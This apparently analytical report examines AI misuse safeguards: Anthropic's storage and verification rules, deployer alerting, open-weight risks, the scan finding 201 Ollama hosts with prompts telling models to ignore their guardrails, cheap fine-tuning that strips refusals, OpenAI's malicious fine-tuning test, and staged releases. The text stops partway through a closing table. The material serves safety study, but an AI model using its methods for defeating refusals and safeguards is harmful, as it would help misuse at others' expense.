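Anthropic also requires identity checks for certain sensitive work, as in its Cyber Verification Program for security professionals. Access to Mythos is stricter, since only approved partners can use it.

Such identity checks affect only people who want to do blocked work, and those people get something in return for applying. The storage rule applied to every business that used Fable 5, including those doing nothing unusual, and took away a right that some had already negotiated. This difference may be why the programme drew complaints about delays and persistent refusals, while the storage rule led companies to reject the model altogether.

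When Anthropic blocks more uses, more people can end up having to apply. Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* extended its cyber safeguards to prevent new or improved ways of breaking widely used cryptography. Academic cryptographers look for such methods as part of their work, so the change could affect people who would not have thought of themselves as a security risk.

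An identity check can't replace monitoring. It establishes who opened the account, but anyone who steals the customer's key can do whatever that customer was allowed to do. A verified customer can also state one purpose and pursue another. Anthropic evidently recognises this, because most participants in the programme must also let it keep their data, and so face both forms of compulsion.

### Who acts on the alerts?

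Making the safeguard compulsory solved the adoption problem for a while. Before September, practically every request to Fable 5 was stored, because the model was not available otherwise. By contrast, nobody knows what share of deployers run a filter, and no recommendation in OpenAI's guide to best practices could achieve such wide adoption. The requirement worked because Anthropic, with the help of its cloud partners, controlled access to the model, and customers wanted the model enough to accept the condition.

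Mainly large customers could still bargain. Anthropic's consultations covered a quarter of the Fortune 100, a group of buyers that Help Net Security rightly calls self-selected. A ten-person software company had no comparable influence. If it is ineligible for the new system, it must accept the June rule or choose another model. It might move to an older Claude model with zero data retention, where there is no monitoring across requests. A strict condition on the best model can thus push some traffic towards less protected models, though these are also less capable of serious harm.

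The large customers' settlement makes the safeguard depend on deployers again, which the June rule had prevented. Anthropic still runs the detection, or has a cloud company run it, but an alert prevents nothing until someone reads it and blocks a key or stops an agent. To use invented figures, if the system detects 80 of every 100 misuse campaigns and customers act in time on half of the alerts, 40 campaigns are stopped. Even perfect detection would raise this only to 50, while customers who always acted in time would raise it to 80. Neither company has published real figures.

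Whether a customer responds to an alert probably depends on who is harmed. If a thief has stolen a bank's key, the bank is paying for the thief's requests and may be blamed for the attack, so it has a strong reason to act quickly. The same is true if one of its own agents breaks into an internal database. The bank has less reason to hurry if an employee is using the model to harm strangers, because others suffer most of the damage. If the company's management is behind the misuse, the alert goes to the people responsible for it. Anthropic's eligibility check presumably makes this last case rare, and its live filters may catch the more obvious requests.

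Even a well-meaning security team can fall behind on reviewing alerts. A bank that sends two million requests a month would have 20 false alerts to clear if one request in 100,000 caused one. At one in 1,000, it would have 2,000, and a real attack could wait in the queue for days. Large banks already employ people for such work, and their staff have clearance to read privileged or confidential text, which is one reason the banks wanted to do the review themselves. Their staff also know the business, so they may recognise a false alarm faster than an outsider would.

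Anthropic has not published how often customers open their Safety Cases, how quickly they respond, or what happens to a customer that ignores a serious alert. The first customers had used the system for less than two weeks by early December, so there would have been little to report. Some of this should be easy to measure later without reading anyone's data. The company that runs the API could record when a security team fetches a case through it, and count the cases that nobody has collected after a week. That count would miss customers who read their cases directly from storage, and it would not show what anyone did with a case after fetching it.

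## What happens to safeguards when anyone can download the model?

Anthropic could make traffic storage a condition of using Fable 5 because every customer had to reach the model through Anthropic or one of its cloud partners. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download. Once people run their own copies of a model, the developer cannot store their traffic or cut off their access, so the safeguards depend on them.

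### What a download ends

According to AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, a developer that releases open weights can no longer detect and disrupt misuse, improve the safeguards as people find weaknesses, control who has access, or withdraw the model. AISI considers these losses permanent.

Suppose the shop in the earlier examples is running a downloaded copy of gpt-oss when OpenAI learns that a certain phrasing gets past the model's refusals. OpenAI can publish a corrected version, but the shop has to hear about it, then download, test and install it. If OpenAI wanted to withdraw the model, it could delete the files from its own page, but the shop's assistant would keep working.

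Once anyone can download a model, its developer can no longer follow the usual cycle of finding misuse and fixing the weakness. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company disrupted misuse operations on its own service between December 2025 and August 2026 and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. The developer of a downloaded model may hear about an attack from the victim or the press, and can improve only its next release.

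The developer may not even know whom to warn. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026), which investigated American companies' use of Chinese models, note that someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. A shop that buys its assistant from a small software firm might be running an old copy of gpt-oss without knowing it, and so would ignore a warning addressed to gpt-oss users. Some copies are also cut off from the internet. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), a news agency's account of the committees' findings, mentions a Chinese military project that called for models from four developers to run on a network with no internet connection.

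### Leaving out a filter and removing a refusal

A deployer that downloads gpt-oss and adds no safeguards still has a model that refuses many harmful requests. The deployer lacks only the external safeguards that OpenAI would run on its own service. Someone who trains the model to stop refusing, however, removes a built-in safeguard.

Developers need different remedies for these two failings. The shop is probably busy or unaware of the problem, so a clearer guide or a filter included in the download might be enough. A modifier who deliberately removed the refusals has already rejected the safeguard, so no guide will help. Deployers can also get a modified model without changing anything themselves, because other people publish modified copies.

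People who download a model can remove its safeguards cheaply. NIST (2026), the US government's standards institute, found that GLM-5.2 appeared harder to trick with clever prompts than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated, but added that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however well they resist prompts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the House committees report that it cost an estimated $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of a newer model from the same company, Z.ai (which they call Zhipu), from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

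Only one person has to pay the $4,400 to remove a model's safeguards, because everyone else can download the modified model for free. That includes a petty fraudster who might not spend that much on phishing emails. Developers are trying to build safeguards that survive modification, which would raise the price of removing them.

Removing refusals matters more as open-weight models improve. The two House committees say an American developer reported in September 2026 that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer was presumably Anthropic, since Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) describes a similar warning from that company. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so it has an interest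 in making such a warning. However, NIST also rated the Z.ai model the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far.

Some people who want a model without refusals mean no harm. The Hugging Face team needed a model that would read an attacker's code, and a crime novelist may want one that will discuss poison. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* describes such models as both useful and dangerous. It adds that evidence about how people use them is anecdotal, because the models run on private computers where the developers can't see the requests.

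### What the Ollama scan found

Some of these private computers are accidentally public. Ollama is a free program for running models on one's own machine. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026 by the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, reports a search for Ollama installations that anyone on the internet could reach. With Censys, a company that scans the internet, the researchers found 175,108 of them in 130 countries over 293 days. (They call each machine a "host", in the networking sense. Most of the owners are probably not in the business of selling access.)

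This total is much larger than the number online at any one time. About 36% of the machines appeared only once, while roughly 23,000 appeared more than 100 times each and produced nearly 76% of all observations. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) counted about 10,600 public machines in a September 2025 snapshot, and about 1,500 of them answered at least one of two test questions. The larger total may also include some machines more than once, because home internet connections can change address.

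Just over 48% of the machines advertised that they could call tools. SentinelLABS considers this the most serious risk, because a stranger who reaches a model with access to company files could ask it for passwords. But a machine may advertise tool calling only because its model supports it, even if the owner hasn't connected any tools or files.

At least 201 machines had standard instructions telling the model to disregard its safety guardrails. The researchers could count only instructions that the software revealed when they queried it, so they would have missed any that a program sent with each request. The count also misses models whose refusals someone has already removed, since those models don't need such instructions.

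The SentinelLABS scan does not show what share of deployers in general weaken their safeguards, because it covers one program and only those users who left it open to the internet. Even within that group, the share is uncertain. Dividing the 201 known cases by all 175,108 machines gives about 0.1%, but the 201 include only the cases that the researchers could see, and they saw tens of thousands of the machines only once and may never have been able to examine them properly. If all 201 belonged to the persistent group of 23,000, the share would be about 0.9%, but SentinelLABS does not report that they did.

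Leaving a machine open to the internet is also a different failing from running a model without safeguards. Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on unless the owner changes a setting. A shop could run gpt-oss on a private server with no filter, log or user check, and the scan would never find it, even though customers' messages would reach the model through the shop's website. A hobbyist whose machine is open might be running a model with all its refusals intact. This lets strangers use the machine at the owner's expense, and SentinelLABS warns that criminals could use it to produce spam or phishing emails for free. A password would stop most of that, but the shop would still have no filter.

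The scan gives some indication of how slowly deployers update. After Meta's Llama, the most common model families were Qwen2 and Gemma2, both from 2024, although Alibaba and Google had released successors by the spring of 2025. An older model isn't necessarily less safe, and some owners may have kept it because it suited their hardware. Still, the scan shows that releasing a new model does not replace the old one on other people's machines.

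Hosting companies can sometimes intervene instead of the developer. Large cloud companies hosted about 32% of the machines, and they can disconnect a customer's server. Another 32% were on home or telecom networks, where SentinelLABS says such controls often don't exist. The researchers couldn't determine the network type for 16% to 19% of the machines, depending on the classification method.

### Modified models on Hugging Face

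The 201 machines relied on instructions, which a model may not follow. Changing the model itself is more reliable, and people openly share the modified models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or descriptions suggested that someone had weakened their safeguards. By September 9, 2025, there were 8,608 such repositories, each usually containing one model, from 1,303 accounts.

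The collection probably includes some models with their refusals intact, because one of the search keywords was "roleplay", and it would miss modified models whose names contained none of the keywords. Hugging Face had more than two million models at the time, so these repositories made up about 0.4% of the site.

People had downloaded the modified models at least 43.1 million times, not counting 837 repositories for which Sokhansanj had no figures. That is slightly more than the 38.4 million downloads of one popular Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The number of users could be far smaller, because a program may download the same model again each time it starts on a new cloud server. The download count could also miss people who got a copy of the file from someone else instead of from Hugging Face.

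Five accounts supplied 60.6% of the downloads and twenty supplied 85.8%. A small number of people therefore publish the modified models that many others use. Hugging Face has content rules and could remove a repository that breaks them, but the copies already downloaded would remain.

Sokhansanj tested the effect of the changes by giving 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones. Nearly all the requests were plainly worded, with no attempt to trick the model. GPT-5 judged whether the models complied, counting partial answers as compliance. Its verdicts matched Sokhansanj's own in 99.7% of 300 checked cases.

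On average, the unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests and the modified models with 80.0%. Compliance rose most for harmful instructions, a category that includes phishing, from practically zero to more than 75%. Smaller modified models sometimes complied as often as far larger ones, so people with ordinary computers could get a similar effect.

The average for unmodified models comes from only five models, and one DeepSeek model raised it by complying 39% of the time. The other four averaged about 14%. Sokhansanj favoured large and recent models from each model family when choosing the 20 modified ones, so the 80% figure doesn't describe all 8,608 repositories or the average download. Still, the difference between the two groups is too large for the choice of models to explain easily.

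A rough calculation can separate the effect of a missing filter from that of a missing refusal. Imagine 1,000 harmful requests and a filter as good as Llama Guard, which blocked 81 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests in the test by Zhang and colleagues. If the filter catches the same share whichever model is behind it, and the requests in the two studies are comparable, the models would answer this many:

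| Model | Without a filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 192 | 36 |
| Modified | 800 | 152 |

The modified model with a filter would answer fewer harmful requests than the unmodified model without one. An honest deployer that prefers a modified model, perhaps because the original refused too many legitimate requests, can therefore regain much of the protection by adding a filter. A fraudster who downloads the same model for private use won't add one.

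At least in 2025, such a person generally had to run the model without a host's help. Sokhansanj checked a large marketplace where hosts sell access to models and found only one modified model of this kind among the 529 on offer. Independent hosts could have offered more, but apparently few wanted to.

### How much use runs through this channel?

Ordinary companies account for much of this use. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. According to IANS, one powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and property owners, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the House committees that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that had each cost at least $5,000 to run.

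These companies took part in the investigation that the committees began in April 2026. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the committees' finding that both start-ups and Fortune 500 companies choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The committees' two Republican chairmen object mainly to dependence on China, and compare the models to the Huawei network equipment that Congress later paid $5 billion to replace. Their concern therefore extends beyond safeguards, but it leaves out companies that run American models such as gpt-oss.

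The three companies in the investigation were examples, so their numbers can't be scaled up to the whole economy. Sales figures don't help either. Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had paid nothing to the Chinese developers, and a company that downloads a free model may leave no record of it outside the company. *Beyond DeepSeek*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), calls the adoption of open models inherently hard to measure.

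Download counts are the usual substitute for data on how much AI use runs through downloaded models. Bot Mutiny cites the committees' figure that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading repository over the previous year, and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that they have overtaken American models in total downloads on platforms such as Hugging Face. These figures show whose open-weight models people prefer, but not what share of all AI use those models account for, because download counts leave out closed models such as Claude.

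Modification is common too, but most of it probably has nothing to do with safeguards. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that Hugging Face held more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. Six months earlier, Sokhansanj had found 1,525 repositories with versions of Qwen-2 and Qwen-3 whose safeguards had apparently been weakened. The two counts use different dates and definitions, but they suggest that only a few percent of the people who adapt Qwen are trying to remove its refusals. The rest may want it to summarise support calls or run on a smaller computer.

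The most direct estimate, from a commentary on the national security site War on the Rocks, is that more than 15% of enterprise AI projects rely on open models from public repositories. This is a rough guide at best, because it counts a small pilot the same as Airbnb's assistant, and some of these projects may use a host rather than run the model themselves. If 15% of harmful requests also went to downloaded models, a safeguard that developers ran on their own services could cover at most 85% of harmful requests. The true limit may be lower, because people with harmful aims have a particular reason to choose a model that nobody else monitors.

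According to the investigation, DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, though it could switch models almost immediately for most other uses. Even a willing deployer might therefore keep a faulty model running for six months after its developer advised everyone to stop using it.

Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This became public only when an independent developer identified the base model. Moonshot can't suspend a Cursor customer or update Composer 2, but Anysphere can do both because it sells the model as part of its own product. A download ends the original developer's control, but the company that builds on the model may then have the same powers over its own customers.

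Those customers still can't judge a model's built-in safeguards if they don't know where the model came from. The committees propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would help a buyer find out whether the product contains a model with a known fault. The list would need to include more than the models' names for the buyer to learn whether anyone had removed a model's refusals or put a filter in front of it.

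### What deployers gain by running the model themselves

Cost clearly matters to companies, but some download a model because they want more control over it, partly to protect their customers. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, therefore went too far when he told Smalley that companies "will, as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money at the start.

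Privacy is the clearest example. A clinic that runs a model on its own server doesn't have to send patients' records to an AI company or let the company store them for 30 days. According to IANS, even the House committees acknowledged that running Chinese models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. But the records can still be exposed if the clinic leaves its server open to the internet.

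Developers' inability to recall open-weight models also has an advantage. AISI describes these models as a dependable base that providers can't change or withdraw. A clinic that has spent months testing an assistant built on one can be sure it will behave the same way next month, whereas a developer might retire or alter a model on its own service. The drawback is that a known weakness stays in place until the clinic acts.

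Outside researchers also benefit from being able to download models. Some of the AISI Model Transparency team's work requires access to the weights, and Sokhansanj could compare model families before and after modification because anyone can download both versions. Some faults can be found only through such work. Outsiders can test a closed model's answers, but they usually can't examine its internals or run it without the developer's filters.

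Supporters of open models also make a political argument. Newsroom America cites Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who thinks the clearest reason for open models is to prevent a mass concentration of power. If three companies ran every capable model, they could decide what kinds of work anyone may do with AI. Hugging Face's experience with refusals during the July attack lends some support to this concern. But the argument doesn't depend on deployers being careful, because it holds that wide access is worth having even though some people will misuse it.

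A careful deployer can protect its users better with a downloaded model than with a developer's standard service. The clinic could keep every log for as long as its rules require, check each answer against its own list of drug interactions, and block requests that a general filter would let through. If a guard model wrongly blocked its toxicologists' requests, the clinic could adjust it without waiting for the developer to approve an exception.

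Some builders who download a model try to add their own safeguards, but how many is unknown. Gao and colleagues interviewed builders, most of them recruited through Hugging Face, and several mentioned filters of their own.

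## What can a developer do if deployers may add nothing?

A developer that is deciding whether to release a model doesn't know how many deployers will add safeguards. It can still calculate how much a given level of adoption would protect. Let *c* be coverage, the share of harmful requests that reach a running safeguard, and let *e* be the share of those requests that the safeguard stops. The share of all harmful requests that gets through is then

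1 − *c* × *e*

Suppose a filter stops 90% of the harmful requests it screens. If it screens 80% of all harmful requests, 28% get through (1 − 0.8 × 0.9), and if it screens only 20%, 82% get through. At 20% coverage, a better filter would barely help, because even one that stopped 99% of the harmful requests it screened would let about 80% of all harmful requests through.

Coverage can fall to 20% without any deployer switching off its filter. This happens if protected services would normally receive 80% of harmful requests, but people take three quarters of those requests to an unprotected service.

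### Why adoption helps more against accidents

Users may get dangerous answers by accident, as when a customer asks a shop's AI assistant which cleaning products are safe to mix. These users aren't seeking out assistants without filters, so the accidents are spread across deployers in line with ordinary traffic, and every deployer that adds a filter prevents some of them. If filters catch 90% of the dangerous requests they cover, raising coverage from 40% to 80% of such requests reduces the share that gets through from 64% to 28%.

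A fraudster who is refused phishing emails by one service can try another, and will have alternatives until nearly every deployer adopts safeguards. Even then, the fraudster can run a downloaded model on a private computer. Partial adoption protects even less against the most severe harms, because someone seeking help with a pathogen may need only one unprotected copy of a model. Against that person, 80% coverage gives much less than 80% of the protection of full coverage.

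Many people who misuse AI are not very persistent, though. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that users can trivially disable a filter released alongside a model, but that such filters are still useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse. The filters also give deployers something ready-made to build into their products.

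The formula counts every request that the filter misses or never receives as a success, which is too pessimistic when the model refuses some of them. If the model refuses a share *b* of these requests, the share of all requests that gets through is (1 − *b*) × (1 − *c* × *e*). Refusals have full coverage at release because every copy of the model has them. Their coverage falls only as people modify the model or switch to modified copies, and thousands of these copies already exist.

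### How OpenAI tested the worst case

The most cautious way to assess a release is to assume that no deployer adds safeguards and that someone removes the model's refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, using a procedure called malicious fine-tuning. Developers of earlier open-weight models had reported how often their models refused unsafe requests, but Wallace and colleagues point out that these refusal rates describe only the released version, which an attacker can change.

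OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, it first rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests until the model almost never refused, with little loss of general ability. It also trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology, using web browsing and specialist material, and in hacking, using practice challenges from security competitions. OpenAI did not release the resulting versions.

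OpenAI compared these versions with two kinds of model:

- Its own closed model o3, with the refusals removed. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.
- Three open-weight models that anyone could already download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

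In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the rest. It answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It averaged about the same as o3 on four further tests run by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. Wallace and colleagues place it below o3 in hacking, while OpenAI's model card describes the two as comparable. Both the paper and the model card put it below the High threshold.

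The altered model was generally the most capable of the open-weight models in biology, but often by a small margin. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capability already available for download, without significantly advancing it. This finding contributed to its decision to release the model.

The comparison probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI did not give the three rival models the same dangerous training. OpenAI also had outsiders review the method. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they considered most urgent.

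However, the result of comparing a model with its rivals depends on when the comparison is made. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing gpt-oss, and their strong results supported OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss would not advance the field much. The same model might have looked more dangerous a few months earlier. If each developer only had to show that its model was at most slightly more capable than the last one released, ten releases in a row could pass, and the tenth could be far more dangerous than the first. A fixed threshold prevents this, and OpenAI also used one.

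The results also apply only to the attack methods of 2025. Someone could train the same weights with better methods in 2027. The tests did not cover phishing emails or leaked delivery addresses, where the shop's own safeguards still matter.

OpenAI could release gpt-oss without showing that any safeguard would hold, because even the most dangerous version it tested was not capable enough to cross the threshold for dangerous capability. A developer whose model does cross it has to make the model less capable in the dangerous areas, make its protections harder to remove, or keep the weights private.

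### Removing dangerous material from the training data

In their research review *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn from huge amounts of text. Developers find it hard to remove knowledge once a model has learned it.

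The strongest evidence for filtering comes from a 2025 study by the UK AI Security Institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. They removed harmful material from training data, trained language models on the rest, and then tried to train the dangerous knowledge back in. Filtering resisted this more than ten times as effectively as defences added after training, with no significant loss of general performance. Casper and colleagues add that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents. The two favourable assessments are not independent, because Kyle O'Brien, the study's first author, was also the review's second author.

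OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. Besides filtering out harmful text, OpenAI roughly halved the material from several biology-related datasets. Wallace and colleagues tested the effect of this reduction by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without it. After both models were trained not to refuse requests, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so the halving had made no substantial difference.

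The two results are compatible. A model trained on half of a very large collection of biology texts may still learn most of what it would from the whole collection, and the comparison with o4-mini doesn't show the effect of removing all of the texts. Wallace and colleagues also suggest, more hopefully, that if halving the biology material made so little difference, an attacker may not gain much by adding more.

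Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering training data works best when a developer removes material on a whole scientific field. It has worked less well for general tendencies, such as toxic language, and for some narrow topics. Filtering is therefore a poor substitute for the shop's safeguards, because a phishing email requires only ordinary business writing, which no developer could remove from the training data.

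Web search weakens the protection further. A filtered model can still use knowledge that someone supplies in a prompt, as the 2025 study confirmed for biological threats. With a search tool, the model might find the relevant textbook or paper itself. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, so a model that lacks the knowledge might also search badly, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

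### Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills

Moonshot AI recently tried to reduce its model's hacking ability, which is harder to separate from useful skills than knowledge of pathogens is. The model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a further-trained version of Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). During the new training, Moonshot noticed that the model was steadily getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Moonshot traced this to security material in two stages of the training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), removed the material from both, and kept the general programming tasks.

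Moonshot then measured the effect on a test in which the model had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model got the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts at each task. These are the results that Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported in October:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
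| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new training had raised Kimi K3's score by 57.2 percentage points, and the removal reversed only 9.5 points of that gain, about a sixth. An attacker who switched from Kimi K3 to the released K3.1 Pro could still exploit more than twice as many of the flaws.

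The effect was probably small partly because a model good at programming can work out many attacks without having studied them. Casper and colleagues list hacking among the skills for which it is unclear whether filtering can remove the harmful part without losing the useful part. Moonshot also started from a finished model, so it could not remove what Kimi K3 had already learned, whereas the UK study filtered the data from the beginning.

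Maier describes Moonshot's aim as keeping its open weights from extending the limits of what AI can do in hacking, rather than making the model harmless. Moonshot considers K3.1 Pro weaker than closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argues that defenders need hacking skills, for example to check old software that rarely gets a security review. The removal looks more successful if the standard is not extending those limits, since it moved the model from above DeepSeek's to below it. The figures don't show how much training someone would need to restore the removed skill.

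### Training a model to resist modification

Developers can also try to make a model's protections hard to remove. One method is to simulate an attack during training. The developer repeatedly tries to train the harmful behaviour back in, and adjusts the model so that these attempts fail. Other methods are meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model.

These defences do much better in their inventors' tests than in independent ones. According to Casper and colleagues, inventors often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred training steps (a step is one small adjustment to the model, usually based on a batch of examples). The UK AI Security Institute writes that a few dozen examples can undo current methods within minutes.

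Defences tend to fail against attacks their inventors didn't prepare for. Many were built to resist only a narrow range, while an attacker can choose from many kinds of data, training settings and changes to the model. The defences that last longer often damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, which would also make it a worse assistant for the shop.

Even a large improvement in these defences might not make attacks much more expensive. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If a new defence made removal a thousand times as expensive, a $50 attack would cost $50,000. This would stop most hobbyists, but it would still take only one well-funded group to spread a modified copy. The defence would do more to prevent accidental damage, such as a contractor weakening the refusals while training the shop's model on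 old support emails.

### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, a developer first gives access to a small group or runs the model only on its own service, watches how people use it, and publishes the weights later. If the developer finds a serious problem before then, it can still change the model or cancel the release.

The time between announcing a model and publishing its weights varies widely across the five releases Commey compares. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it in 2019. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights after 11 days, during which anyone could use the model on its service. Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss could be downloaded on the day they were announced. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot again opened its own service first and promised the weights within 12 days.

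A developer can do more with the waiting time if it gives the model to defenders first, so that they can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get it. Commey calculates the chance that a typical defender finishes in time, meaning before the public release and before a skilled attacker obtains a similar model elsewhere:

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders put protections in place, λ is the rate at which skilled attackers find a substitute, τ is the length of the head start in years, and e is about 2.718. Commey's illustrative values are μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, so a defender takes about five months on average and an attacker about thirteen. With these values, a head start of 11 days would succeed about 7% of the time and one of 264 days about 66%. Even an unlimited head start would succeed only 72% of the time, because some attackers find a substitute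 first.

The 7% figure applies to a hypothetical 11-day head start for defenders, since Moonshot's 11 days were not reserved for them. Still, a wait of a week or two is probably long enough to notice an obvious fault but far too short for hospitals and small software projects to repair their systems.

A developer could also let people download most of the model but keep a few layers on its own server. Nobody could then run the complete model without the developer, which could refuse service to someone who misused it. Casper and colleagues describe two obstacles. The user's computer has to exchange data with the server for every word fragment the model produces, which is slow, and attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small. Researchers don't yet know how much of a large model a developer would have to hold back.

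The final stage can't be reversed, but the developer has some influence afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that a developer stop offering downloads of a model that proves harmful, which slows its spread, and quickly release a safer replacement to give people a reason to switch.

### What open-weight developers report doing

Casper and colleagues checked how many developers describe these protections. They took the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released a language model in 2025, and read the technical reports and model cards for each one's most downloaded model family from that year.

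| Protection | Model families whose documents mention it (of 10) |
|---|---|
| Removing unsafe training data | 6 |
| Testing the model after harmful modification | 1 (gpt-oss) |
| Training to resist modification | 0 |
| Staged release | 0 |
| Ways to trace copies and modified versions | 0 |

The six mentions of data removal range from a sentence or two for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 to a full section for IBM's Granite 3.3. Some concern later stages of training, where removal may protect less than in pretraining. DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5, an earlier model from Z.ai, are among the four families whose documents mention none of the five protections.

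The count may miss protections that developers used but didn't describe, and it leaves out Kimi K3.1 Pro because it dates from October 2025. The zero for training that resists modification is understandable, since such training works badly. The low figure for testing is harder to excuse, because OpenAI has shown that a developer can do it and it requires no new invention, although few developers could match OpenAI's budget. Several of these companies, including Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia, have released guard models, but these help only if deployers install them.

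### The dispute over withholding weights

If a developer can't make its model safe enough to modify, it can refuse to publish the weights. The main argument for refusing is that open-weight models have "no undo button," a phrase from *Beyond the Binary* (2025), a report by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. Casper and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated in April 2025. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

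Özcan and colleagues add that the lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence of safety, because models keep getting more capable and nobody systematically tracks their misuse. A developer might not discover that its model had become dangerous until someone had used it to cause harm.

The opposing argument is that one company achieves little by withholding a model's weights if its rivals publish similar models. If Moonshot had kept the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro private, an attacker could still have downloaded DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which scored higher on Moonshot's own hacking test. Withholding weights also hinders defenders, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to analyse the attack on its systems.

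This argument is weaker for a company whose model is well ahead of any downloadable model. The Decoder cites an estimate from the UK AI Security Institute that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. A leading company that withholds its weights can therefore delay public access to comparable abilities by perhaps half a year, which is enough time to fix many software flaws. The institute still warned that the growing hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse."

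The argument about rivals can also become circular, because Moonshot can justify a release by citing DeepSeek's model, and DeepSeek can then cite Moonshot's next one. Neither has a reason to stop releasing models. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. They see this as a reason for common standards, under which developers would open a model in steps as evidence of its safety accumulated. These standards would need to include Chinese developers, or they would mainly change which company's model people download.

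### When withholding works

Commey models this dispute mathematically, focusing on whom developers delay by withholding an AI model. Skilled attackers, such as state agencies, may steal the model, copy it using its answers or obtain a foreign one. Defenders with little money often can't do any of these. A third group, opportunistic misusers, would use a model that was free and easy to get but wouldn't look for a substitute if it were withheld.

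If a group finds substitutes at rate λ, the chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). This is also the share of the model's usefulness that an immediate release would add for that group after *t* years. With Commey's illustrative rates, the share after one year is 39% for skilled attackers, 50% for defenders and nearly 100% for opportunists. The argument about rivals is therefore strongest for skilled attackers, who would probably have found a substitute anyway. It fails for opportunists unless a comparable model is already free to download, which would give them a substitute too.

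Commey compares four policies, and each of them is best under some conditions:

| Conditions in the model | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Very little opportunistic misuse | Publish the weights with minimal restrictions |
| Moderate misuse | Publish the weights with default safeguards |
| Higher misuse, but wide access is valuable for defence | Give defenders a head start, then publish |
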